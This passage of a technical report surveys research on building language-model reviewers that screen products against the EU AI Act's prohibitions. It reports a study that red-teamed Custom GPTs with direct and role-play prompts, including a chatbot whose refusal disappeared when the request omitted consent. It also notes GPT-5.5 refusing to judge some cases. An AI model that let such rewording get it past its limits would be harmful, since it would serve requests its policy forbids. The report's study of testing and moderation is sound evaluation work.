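Most screening, including Meta's, starts with forms and descriptions because they cost the least. But they contain only what the applicant thinks to write, and people without legal training leave out facts that matter. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 undergraduates read civil cases for two minutes each and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the facts the dispute depended on, while the other students included 68.1% in messages that were almost as long.

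Documents, code and tests depend less on what the applicant considers relevant. Source code would show whether the call-centre tool sends audio to a model, but if another company runs that model, the code shows only the request and the reply. None of these sources establishes the product's purpose, but its website is useful for that. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials, so a page promising managers that they can "spot unhappy agents" is legal evidence of that purpose.

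The sources will sometimes conflict. If the form mentions only transcripts but the code uploads recordings, the reviewer model should keep both findings, note the source of each, and treat the input type as unsettled. The form may be outdated or deliberately misleading, and the model can escalate the case without establishing which.

Existing compliance tools mostly rely on users' own answers, the easiest evidence to collect. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined 12 public tools that claim to tell users what the AI Act requires of them. Eight were questionnaires, two were chat assistants, and two analysed technical material such as benchmark results or model documentation. Only three accepted documents. Ten covered the prohibitions in Article 5, but only four or five covered each of the duties on matters such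 as data governance, record-keeping and cybersecurity, which nobody can verify with a handful of questions. One questionnaire also produced a numerical compliance score, which looked precise but was based on the user's unsupported claims.

### Asking for facts, not conclusions

An intake form works better when its questions are about things that the applicant can observe and someone else could check. The easiest way to write the form is to turn each heading of the law into a question, such as "Does your product use prohibited emotion recognition?", but then applicants who may not know the law have to judge whether their own product violates it.

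| Asks for a legal conclusion | Asks for an observable fact |
|---|---|
| Does the system recognise emotions? | List every label, score and alert the system can produce. |
| Does it process biometric data? | Does it receive audio, video, images, sensor readings or text? |
| Is it for use in the workplace? | Whose voices, faces or messages reach the system, even by accident, and why are those people there? |
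| Is there a safety reason? | What danger does an alert prevent, and what does the recipient do next? |
| Do supervisors have access? | Which types of account can open the results? Attach the permission settings. |

Intended use and possible misuse need separate questions, because some clauses, such as the 2026 ban on selling generators of intimate images, also cover outcomes the seller did not intend. Each question should cover one fact and avoid negatives. Tao and colleagues found a confusing double negative in a yes/no question in one of the 12 tools. Someone reading the answers to such a question cannot tell a mistaken click from a considered answer.

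### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how employees without a legal background classify AI systems under the AI Act. They built a web tool that led users through a decision tree to determine, in order, whether the Act applies, whether the product counts as an AI system, whether it falls under a prohibited practice, and whether it is high-risk or subject to transparency duties. Two legal experts checked the logic. All 78 participants worked for one global company with more than 100,000 employees.

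Eleven of them classified a real project of their own while sharing their screen with at least two members of the research team. The projects ranged from automated heating and ventilation to software that looks for fights in video from trains. The team took notes, grouped the recurring problems and asked participants whether they agreed with the findings. Another 67 employees then used the tool alone and filled in a questionnaire. The tool logged how long they spent on each question and which help they opened.

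Legal terms caused much of the trouble. Participants struggled to decide whether their product was an "AI system". They found "safety component" even harder, because the Act defines it differently from the EU's Machinery Regulation, and an engineer who knew the other definition could apply it without noticing the mistake. On the Article 5 question, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended use, which often led them to the wrong answer. People whose products had many functions or were still changing found it hard to say what they were classifying.

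Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether any of 20 other EU product laws required an outside assessment. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of each law. Users answered yes or no, or chose from a list ending in "none of the above". Those who were unsure could explain their doubt in a text field, but the text did not affect the result.

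The users who worked alone opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help. Links to the text of the Act were the least effective support. Only about 9% opened an expert's contact details, yet access to an expert received the highest rating in the questionnaire. Ratings of expert access were also more divided than the others, probably because most people did not need an expert but the rest needed one badly. Only half of the observed participants who answered felt confident using the tool without assistance.

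These results measure confidence and clicks. Schnitzer and colleagues saw people misclassify systems but did not check every answer against a key, so the study gives no error rate and cannot show how many errors the definitions, examples or experts prevented. The study does identify which questions an intake form should not leave to the applicant. An engineer can list a product's inputs, outputs, users and human oversight, and the reviewer model or a lawyer can then decide whether the product contains a "safety component".

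### Recording unknown as unknown

If the call-centre form doesn't mention audio and the reviewer model records "no audio", the tool is treated as outside Article 5(1)(f) and goes on sale. Recording a missing fact as "no" leads to a missed violation if the ban requires that fact, and to a wrongful rejection if an exception requires it.

Language models are prone to deciding cases without the facts they need, as Afane, Ouyang and colleagues showed with unemployment claims in *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026). They wrote 250 questions with help from Colorado's labour department and withheld at least one decisive fact from 56% of them. Four AI systems were given the relevant law and the department's guidance, but on average they answered "inconclusive" in only 15% of the incomplete cases (range 8% to 30%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although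 none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

One prompt told the models to withhold a decision when critical facts were missing. With this prompt, GPT 5.2 deferred on 90% of the incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it deferred too often. A checklist procedure using three instances of the model worked better. The first listed the legal requirements, the second marked each as satisfied, with a quotation, or as unaddressed, and the third reviewed the marks and decided whether the gaps mattered. This procedure was 89% accurate on both complete and incomplete cases. When a single instance did all three jobs, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped to 75%.

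Newer models have replaced the four that Afane and colleagues tested, but the weakness remains. When Zhang and colleagues asked ten models to tell complete legal consultations from incomplete ones, the best, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 of only 0.72, averaged over the two kinds. The checklist also treats any uncontradicted statement as true. That may be reasonable for a first look at a benefit claim but is riskier when a company describes its own product.

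A model that is offered a third answer may not use it properly. In *ContextLens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about individual provisions of the AI Act and the GDPR, with "not sure" or "none of the above" among the options, and used a program to combine the answers. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 71% to 88% on the AI Act cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 92% to 83% on the GDPR cases.

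One of Gemini's failures shows how this can happen. Microsoft had told users about changes to its privacy policy, but the case description did not mention whether they had consented or whether any law required the processing. Gemini answered "no" to both questions when it should have answered "not sure". The program therefore classified the processing as prohibited, while the benchmark's answer was "permitted". Li and colleagues think the model may have been right, but the description did not support either "no".

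They also report that nearly every case lacked some relevant fact. For the GDPR cases, where the models could answer "not sure", the share was between 98.6% and 100%. The similar figure for the AI Act cases is less reliable because it counts "none of the above" as an unknown, and that answer can also mean that nothing on the list applied. An intake form should therefore offer both "none of these" and "I don't know".

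### Asking only what could change the verdict

Most submissions will have gaps, and asking about all of them would exhaust applicants. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) developed a way to choose the questions, using scores that doctors calculate in emergency departments. A language model reads the patient's notes and records each finding as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation. If the quotation does not occur in the notes, a program changes the entry to unknown. The program then calculates every score still possible and asks about a finding only if the answer could change the patient's risk category.

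On one scale for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 mean moderate risk. A patient has two points so far, and a missing blood test could add up to two more. That could bring the total to 4, which is moderate risk, so the program prompts the user for the test result. If the patient had no points, the test could not change the category, and the program would skip it.

The formula for Article 5(1)(f) also lets the reviewer skip unnecessary questions. If good evidence shows that a product infers no emotions, it is outside the clause whatever its input, and the reviewer need not ask about audio. If the product infers employees' emotions at work and no exception applies, the outcome depends on the input type. The program has to repeat this calculation for every clause.

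Vera Zúñiga tested the method on 1,200 synthetic cases, with a simulated doctor answering the questions. The method put 99.4% of patients in the right category and asked an average of 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every missing finding was equally accurate but took 1.78 questions per case. When the program treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and 8.5% of patients were placed in a category below their true risk. An AI agent that chose its own questions did as well as the program when the simulated doctor was perfect (99.6%), but worse when the doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or did not know (83.5%, against 87.0% for the program).

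Real documents had more gaps, and only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the category. Product rules are also less clear-cut than medical scores, so the method suits only the elements with definite answers, such as the input type.

### Whether follow-up questions help

A reviewer model needs explicit instructions to ask questions, because models seldom do so on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely asked for clarification, even though they could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. Claude models asked most often, but still for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

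Zhang and colleagues measured how much asking questions helps models predict court decisions. They took 432 Chinese civil judgments and wrote two consultations for each, one complete and one without the facts that decided the dispute. Models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. In one condition, the models could first question a simulated client for up to three rounds. The score is a weighted kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" carries the largest penalty.

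| | No questions | Model's own questions | Questions that recovered the missing facts | Questions that did not | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.303 | 0.592 |

Asking questions helped these three models, but it closed only about a quarter to two-fifths of the performance gap between incomplete and complete facts. The average gain across ten models was 0.041, and two models did slightly worse after asking. Models did worse with questions that missed the decisive facts than with no questions, perhaps because a longer conversation looked like a fuller record. Choosing a useful question was also hard. Given two attempts, Claude Opus 5 failed to ask even one relevant and answerable question in about 26% of the incomplete cases.

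The effect would probably be in the same direction for product review, but of a different size. The clients were simulated and cooperative, and a court's decision is harder to predict than whether a tool uses audio. A product reviewer also starts with a list of elements, so it can ask about the one still marked unknown instead of guessing what matters.

An older experiment supports this. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes an intake tool built for legal aid in Missouri that could accept a tenant's case, deny it or ask another question. In eight models' first responses to test cases, the most common error was asking an unnecessary question. But an experienced lawyer who reviewed 11 full conversations found that 63% lacked a follow-up question that would have improved the intake. A fixed list of undecided elements should reduce both kinds of error.

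In conversation, a model may also change its verdict because the applicant objects. Tao and colleagues recorded a chat assistant that classified a system as prohibited, then switched to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was closer to the truth, but the objection had prompted the change. In product review, an applicant's follow-up answer should change the verdict only by changing a recorded fact. If the applicant cannot supply the fact after a fixed number of questions, the case should go to a person.

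### Testing behaviour: the Custom GPT study

A reviewer can test a product once it runs. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues did this on a large scale with Custom GPTs in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025). Anyone can make these chatbots from OpenAI's models by writing instructions, uploading files and connecting outside services. OpenAI reviews the chatbots before they appear in its GPT Store, but outsiders cannot see their configuration and can judge them only by their answers.

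The researchers chose three clauses of OpenAI's usage policy and searched the store for related words, such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". They found 821 chatbots and completed the tests on 782. The clauses were short and vague, so the researchers expanded each into explicit criteria with examples. For instance, the ban on chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" became a list that included a chatbot presenting itself as a partner, engaging in romantic role-play and encouraging emotional dependency.

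GPT-4o wrote ten test prompts for each chatbot, based on its title, its description and the policy area. Half were direct requests for something the policy forbids, and half placed such a request within a story or role. A program submitted the prompts through the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the expanded policy and returned a label with a short reason.

Before relying on the judge, three researchers labelled 30 prompts and answers by hand. They agreed well on the direct prompts (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.826, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all on the indirect ones (0.126), so the main study used only the five direct prompts per chatbot. One researcher then labelled 40 more direct examples, and the judge's labels matched them with an F1 of 0.975.

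That figure is one error in 40. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 13%. The test also covered only direct requests, and one person supplied the correct answers. The result shows that the judge could apply these three expanded clauses to plain cases, but not that it can recognise violations in general.

In the main study, 459 of the 782 chatbots (58.7%) gave at least one answer that the judge considered a violation.

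| Area | OpenAI's rule | Chatbots with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | No chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship | 98.0% |
| Academic work | No academic dishonesty | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | No compromising other people's privacy | 7.4% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of search terms. More searches for "coding" would have lowered it and more for "girlfriend" would have raised it, so it is not an estimate for the GPT Store as a whole.

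It also depends on the rule that one bad answer is enough to fail a chatbot. That rule suits a test of whether a product can do something forbidden, but it makes the judge's mistakes add up. If a judge wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag a fully compliant chatbot about 12% of the time over five prompts (1 − 0.975⁵). The actual rate of false alarms was probably lower, at least in cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of chatbots failed for any reason. The rule can also miss violations, since a chatbot that passes five direct questions may still fail in a longer conversation.

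The violations came mainly from OpenAI's own models. The researchers gave plain GPT-4 the same prompts they had used on 688 of the chatbots, and the overall result was the same in 93% of cases. Of these 688 Custom GPTs, 382 (56%) failed, and GPT-4 failed on 362 (53%) of the same sets of prompts. GPT-4o gave nearly identical results. Customisation made some chatbots worse, notably romantic ones that adopted a partner's persona or advertised similar services elsewhere. But one popular chatbot failed by writing a complete university essay, although its description offered only to search and summarise documents.

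A clause that prohibits chatbots "dedicated to" romance concerns the product's purpose, but five prompts that request romance mainly measure what the chatbot will do when asked. A reviewer should run the same tests on the underlying model and count only the difference against the product. The model provider is responsible for fixing the failures that appear in both, unless the policy makes the applicant responsible for blocking them.

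Tests of the cybersecurity chatbots showed how much the wording of a test matters. One chatbot gave technical help with a monitoring tool when the request mentioned network administration, but refused when the request said that the people monitored had not consented. When the request didn't mention consent, the chatbot helped again, in effect assuming that consent had been given.

Testing of this kind is cheap. Writing the prompts and judging the answers cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot, compared with roughly $1.25 for five minutes of a human reviewer's time. Getting access to the chatbots was harder. OpenAI offered no programming interface for Custom GPTs, so the researchers automated the website, which violated its terms of service, and were limited to 50 messages every three hours. A platform testing its own store would not face these restrictions. When Rodriguez and colleagues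 reported their findings, OpenAI asked them to submit a public form for each chatbot, and two weeks later it had removed seven.

The call-centre tool needs a different test, because asking it for something forbidden won't reveal what it infers. The reviewer could record an actor reading the same words calmly and then angrily, and submit both recordings. If the tool labels only the angry reading "frustrated", it is using the voice and not just the transcript, even if the form states otherwise. Identical labels would be weaker evidence that it ignores the voice, since it might still respond to tone in other speakers. A later update could also make it start using the voice, which is a reason to repeat the test after approval.

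## Choosing and building the reviewer

A reviewer model can get its policy from the prompt, its training, a searchable index or a library of past decisions. The choice affects how accurate the reviewer is, what each review costs and how much work a policy change requires.

### From a probability to a verdict

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out the basic form for moderation at Meta. The model reads instructions *I*, a policy *P* and some content *C*, and estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. A threshold τ turns that estimate into a verdict:

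flag if Pr(violation | *I*, *P*, *C*) ≥ τ

In product review, *C* is the submission together with any facts the reviewer has gathered. A product reviewer also needs two thresholds because it has three possible verdicts. For example, it might reject at 0.9 or above, allow at 0.1 or below, and escalate everything in between. The right values depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If a decisive fact is still unknown, the case should go to a person whatever the probability.

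The probability usually comes from the end of the model's answer. Just before a model writes "true" or "false", it assigns a probability to each word, and a program can read those values if the provider exposes them. This works poorly for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning has already stated the verdict and the probability is therefore almost always close to 0 or 1.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to sample several lines of reasoning and average the results. If *q* is everything the model reads and *r* is one line of reasoning, then

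Pr(violation | *q*) = the average over *r* of Pr(violation | *r*, *q*)

With the threshold set so that 90% of flagged items were real violations, averaging samples raised recall on one Meta task by three to five percentage points, with no further gain beyond four samples. The other remedy was to have the model decide, answer specific questions about the evidence, and then decide again. On a different task, recall measured the same way rose from 5% to 59%.

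Scores that bunch at the extremes are a problem for a company that wants few false alarms. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on chatbot conversations, using a test from their own company, Reflection. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave good verdicts, but its scores did not separate doubtful cases from clear ones. It caught 87.3% of harmful requests when allowed to flag up to 10% of safe ones, but only 46.6% when the limit was 5%.

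A company can get a rougher but more useful number by running the same review five times and counting the rejections. If the results differ, a person decides. Matching results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that accepts the label "wellbeing dashboard" without question will probably do so all five times.

### A general model with the policy in its prompt

The simplest reviewer is a general-purpose model that reads the whole policy with each submission. When the policy changes, someone edits the text and runs the test cases again. In the Bluesky experiment, judging a post against about 3,000 words of policy cost one to two cents. Even if reviewing a product submission cost a hundred times as much, 20,000 reviews a year would cost $20,000 to $40,000, so a company reviewing its own products has little reason to choose a weaker model to save money.

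Accuracy is a bigger worry, especially when rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 chatbot conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policies contained separate rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions. At the hardest level, the rules were rewritten in the terms of a fictional framework, so a model could not rely on what it already knew. Models had to list every rule a conversation broke, and the table gives the share of conversations for which the list was exactly right.

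| | Separate rules (about 16) | With exceptions and conditions (about 29) | Fictional framework (about 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scoring is stricter than product screening requires. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a single error made the whole answer wrong, but a product reviewer can reach the right verdict after finding only one of several violations. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and chose the labels. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled, so some apparent failures are probably labelling errors. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and would probably do better.

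The kinds of error are more informative than the scores. When the rules were separate, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. When the policy had exceptions, most models made more errors on the exceptions than on anything else. They relied on a phrase that resembled the condition for an exception and missed the context that ruled it out. In product review, a model could see the word "safety" in a sales pitch, wrongly apply a safety exception, and let a banned emotion detector through.

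More reasoning helped when rules interacted. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference to its score on separate rules, but added 5.5 points on exceptions and 14.5 on the fictional frameworks. This score allows for small errors. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model work through a task in steps, raised its exact matches on policies with exceptions from 33.3% to 41.1%. A policy like Article 5, with its definitions and exceptions, is worth the extra expense of more reasoning.

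GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the cases. Software that treats a missing verdict as a pass would allow those products, so a refusal has to count as an escalation.

### Open-weight models that read any policy

A company that does not want to send unreleased product plans to an outside AI provider can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. Some of these models are trained specifically to apply whatever policy they receive. As with a general model, changing the policy requires only new text and new tests.

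OpenAI released two models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both reason through the policy before giving a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to classify each text under several policies at once. The larger model gave the correct label under every policy for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI's unreleased Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

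The report also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where explainable labels matter more than speed. Product review fits all of these. But in the SafePyramid results, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b almost never found the right set of violations when it read a whole policy with exceptions. Taking one rule at a time raised its score from 2.0% to 42.3%, so a company that uses this model should give it one rule per call.

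Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter model, on policies that contradict one another. The same post might violate a strict hate speech policy and comply with a permissive one, so the model had to apply the policy it was given rather than rely on what hate speech usually looks like. CoPE answers with a single digit in under a fifth of a second. On the researchers' own hate speech test, its F1 was 0.91, against 0.87 for GPT-4o, an older general model. On harassment, CoPE's F1 dropped to 0.73 and GPT-4o's to 0.30.

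CoPE's training makes it a poor match for products. The researchers deliberately left out policies that require a reader to infer someone's intentions or check whether a claim is true. Product rules often depend on purpose and on the applicant's claims. The model also cannot answer "unclear" and gives no reasons, and the researchers tested it only in English.

Newer models of this type are not much better. Shieldstral, which Mistral AI released in August 2026, takes a yes-or-no question about a policy and returns a continuous score (*Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*). In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, it caught 40.4% of harmful requests and 65.7% of harmful responses while flagging at most 5% of safe ones. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces an eight-billion-parameter model that was more accurate than GPT-5.2 on one set of custom policies but had a lower F1 on another. On the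 first set, it still caught fewer violations than GPT-5.2 (82.2% versus 93.8%), which makes it a worse choice for a company worried about missing violations.

Older safety classifiers are unsuitable for this screening because most of them expect a fixed list of harms. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested five specialised models on custom criteria, and all of them did worse on average than a general model of similar size.

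### Training the policy into the model

A company can also train a classifier on labelled decisions so that it can screen items without being given the policy. Iris Content Guard, which generates no text, learned 14 categories of harm this way from 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 scored by a larger model. With at most 5% of safe items flagged, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. No other model in the comparison caught more than 70.6% of the requests or 66.3% of the responses. At their highest reasoning settings, the general-purpose models used 5 to 14 times as much computing power per item.

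Those results favour Iris somewhat, because Reflection trained it on the same policy that the test used. Labelling is the larger obstacle for product review. Few companies have 60,000 decided submissions, and adding a prohibition means collecting new examples and training again. Both new bans in the 2026 amendment to Article 5 would have required this.

Reinforcement learning needs far fewer examples. The model answers each training case several times, and a program or another model scores every answer. Training then makes the better answers more likely. In the method that Liu and colleagues used, answer *i* has an advantage of

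*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

where *R*ᵢ is its score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that case. An answer therefore gains only by beating the model's other attempts at the same case.

On three moderation tasks from Meta's products, training on a few hundred examples often worked as well as ordinary training on tens of thousands. The most useful examples were those on which the untrained model gave different verdicts on repeated runs. Training on 61 of them produced an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677. Finding these examples requires no labels, so a company could run its reviewer several times on old submissions and ask its lawyers to label only those with mixed verdicts.

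Rewarding only the right verdict shrank the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and eventually the model did little more than assert a label. Liu and colleagues added rewards for format, for length and for reasoning that followed the policy. On one task, the reward for reasoning raised an eight-billion-parameter model's F1 by 12 points. When they trained on labelled examples before using reinforcement learning, the model justified the correct label with plausible explanations that had no basis in the policy. That is a risk for a company that has to show applicants its reasons.

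This design also needs staff who know how to train models. On one task, recall at 90% precision rose from 18% to 85% when the researchers increased the number of answers in each training step from 128 to 2,048. Labels are slow to obtain too. At Meta, expert reviewers take a couple of months to prepare and then produce a few hundred labels a week.

The trained model still reads the policy in its prompt, so it may handle a small edit. But its training rewarded decisions under the old policy, so a company that changes what the policy prohibits will probably have to relabel the affected cases and train the model again. EPIC's objection that a model will reproduce the company's past threshold for approval applies fully to this design.

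### Retrieving the relevant articles

When a policy is too long for a model to apply reliably, a search step can first select the relevant clauses, so that the reviewer model reads only those. In SafePyramid, GPT-5.5's exact matches on policies with exceptions rose from 35.3% to 51.5% when it checked one rule at a time, which suggests how much this could help. But the benchmark organised the relevant context for each rule in advance. A real search would sometimes return the wrong clauses, so the figure is closer to an upper limit. *RePolicy* (2026) proposes training one model both to select the policies and to apply them.

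A search error is serious because nobody sees it. When the search misses the decisive clause, the record for that product contains a careful review of irrelevant clauses. If the search finds the decisive clause for 95% of prohibited products, and the model then recognises 90% of those violations, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

Two precautions would reduce such errors. The search should use facts the reviewer has established, such as "infers anger from employees' voices", rather than the applicant's phrase "wellbeing dashboard", which resembles nothing in Article 5. It should also return each clause with its definitions and exceptions. Without the definition in Article 3(39), for example, the reviewer would not see that Article 5(1)(f) is limited to biometric data.

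The index is easy to update after a policy change, provided that someone removes the old text. But a company screening only against Article 5 does not need to search for the right prohibition, because the list of ten prohibited practices is short enough for a model to check every one. Retrieval is more useful for the long guidelines behind each clause, or for policies as long as Meta's, which runs to more than 26,000 words.

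### Retrieving precedents

A reviewer can also look up how earlier reviews decided similar products. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system that bases its verdicts entirely on past decisions. It screens posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu for hostility between men and women. One model extracts a post's riskiest passages, main claim, topic and style. A second turns this summary into a list of numbers, which a program uses to find the 16 most similar posts in a library of labelled posts. Each of the 16 counts as a vote for its own label if its similarity to the new post meets a threshold set for that stored post. If none meets its threshold, the system sends the new post to a person.

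The researchers collected 50,000 posts with four risk levels, put 40,000 of them in the library and tested the system on 5,000 others. They then introduced exemptions that changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. Averaged over the four levels, the results were:

| | Precision / recall before the change | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
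| Model that reads the policy and similar cases | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

CaseLaw adapted without retraining because people had supplied the new labels in its library. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 posts needed a new label. Lu and colleagues suggest using similarity and keyword searches to find the affected cases and having moderators check them, which is still a lot of work after a large revision. They also call the method "training-free", but it includes an extraction model that they had trained on 100,000 annotated posts.

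Few companies could use the voting system to screen products, because it works best with a large, balanced library of cases. The average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases, compared with 83.8% with 40,000. It also fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. If only 2% of submissions are prohibited, an unedited archive would contain 49 approvals for every rejection, and most votes would result in approval.

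Similarity is also a poor guide when one fact decides the case. The call-centre tool that analyses voices and the version that scores transcripts could have nearly identical descriptions, yet only one is banned. CaseLaw stores the reasons for each decision but doesn't use them in the vote.

For products, it makes more sense to show a general model a few precedents with their reasons, ask which facts differ, and have it apply the policy itself. In the Bluesky experiment, however, showing models the most similar past decisions doubled the share of harmless posts they flagged. Each set of precedents should therefore include approved near misses as well as rejections, and the reason for each should name the deciding element.

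A company without a case history could begin with the examples in the European Commission's guidelines. Trinity College Dublin's project *EU AI Act’s High-Risk & Prohibited AI Use Cases* proposes a database of examples from the guidelines and a tool that finds the ones closest to a free-text description of an AI system. The university lists the project as available and gives no results. Such a tool could find the Commission's call-centre example for a reviewer, who would still have to check whether the new product uses audio.

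### A second model that checks the first

Asking a model to check its own verdict may make the verdict less accurate. Biskupski and Kleber had six models judge chatbot answers and then gave each model its own reasoning and verdict to correct. Accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. GPT-4o lost only about 0.01 in F1, while smaller models lost more. The test used 534 items and models from around 2024, and a current model might do better. But the models had no new information in the second pass, and the prompt's wording encouraged them to find fault with a first answer that was usually right.

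The experiment does not cover checks by a different model. A company that wants one should hide the first verdict from the second model, so that it judges independently, and send disagreements to a person. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of prohibited products and wrongly flag 5% of permitted ones, as in the hypothetical queue of 1,000 submissions. If their errors were independent and a flag from either counted, recall would rise to 99% (1 − 0.1²), but the number of wrongly flagged products would nearly double, from 49 to about 96. The real gain in recall would be smaller because two models often make the same mistakes, particularly when both rely on the same misleading description.

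Having a second model check only the claimed exceptions is probably better value than a broader check, because models in the SafePyramid test made many of their mistakes there.

### Clearing safe applicants first

At high volume, a company can save money by identifying the clearly acceptable cases and concentrating on the rest. Google tried this with advertisers. Its usual classifiers judged ads one at a time and sometimes flagged harmless ones. Bad advertisers also submitted many similar ads, hoping a few would pass. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had a model judge the advertiser as a whole.

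Running the model on every advertiser would have cost too much, so the team selected those whose ads the existing classifiers seemed to flag too often. For each one, a program built a profile from a sample of ads, the advertiser's domains, its targeting choices and what Google already knew about the business. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then summarised the advertiser, described its products and determined whether it violated Google's policy on content unsuitable for families. The team labelled several hundred advertisers by hand, split them into three groups, used two to improve the prompt and kept the third for the final test.

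The model had 97% precision and 95% recall in identifying acceptable advertisers. Of those it cleared, 97% were acceptable, and it cleared 95% of all acceptable advertisers. The share of violators it cleared matters more for safety, and can be worked out from these figures and the overall accuracy of 95%. About 37% of the advertisers in the sample must have been violators, and the model cleared roughly 5% of them. Because the published figures are rounded, the share of violators cleared could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, even before allowing for the small sample.

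How good a given precision is depends on the base rate. If only 2% of applicants were violators, clearing everyone would be 98% precise. In the queue of 1,000 at that rate, a model that cleared 95% of permitted products and 5% of prohibited ones would pass 931 permitted products and 1 prohibited one, leaving 68 for closer review. That would be an excellent result, but Google's test doesn't show that those rates would hold for products or for another policy.

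Wallace and colleagues expected better models and further prompt work to improve the results. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is now several generations old, so the 2024 figures are a poor estimate of what a current model would achieve. In 2025, OpenAI reported that it also sorts cases before an expensive review, using small, fast classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner assesses. In both arrangements, violations that the first step misses never reach the careful reviewer.

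For products, the first step should rely more on facts than on reputation, since a respectable firm can submit a prohibited feature. A program could clear a submission if, for every clause in the policy, solid evidence shows that at least one element required for a violation is absent. All other submissions would go to the full review.

### Matching the design to the work

A company that reviews a few thousand products a year should usually start with a strong general model, give it one policy clause at a time, and add precedents with explanations as the company collects them. The other designs make sense for higher volumes, confidential material or very long policies.

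| Design | Volume | Stakes | Pace of policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, whole policy in the prompt | Up to tens of thousands of reviews a year | Moderate, for policies with few exceptions | Fast: edit the text and retest |
| General model, one clause at a time | Low to medium, since each clause needs a call | High, or policies with many exceptions | Fast: edit the clause and retest |
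| Open-weight model that reads the policy | High, or any volume of confidential submissions | Low to moderate, with people taking doubtful cases | Fast: edit the text and retest |
| Classifier with the policy trained in | Millions of short, similar items | Low for each item | Slow: collect new labels and retrain |
| Reinforcement learning on past decisions | High and steady, with a few hundred expert labels | Moderate | Slow: relabel, retrain and retest |
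| Retrieval of articles | Any, if the policy is too long to check in full | Moderate, because search errors are invisible | Fast: replace the old text in the index |
| Explained precedents for a general model | Low to medium | High, especially near a boundary | Medium: review every affected precedent |
| Independent second model | Low to medium, since it doubles the cost and adds escalations | High | As fast as the slower of the two models |
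| Clearing safe submissions first | High, with few violations | Low for the clauses it covers, with full review of the rest | Medium: recheck the clearing rules after each change |

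## Testing accuracy before use

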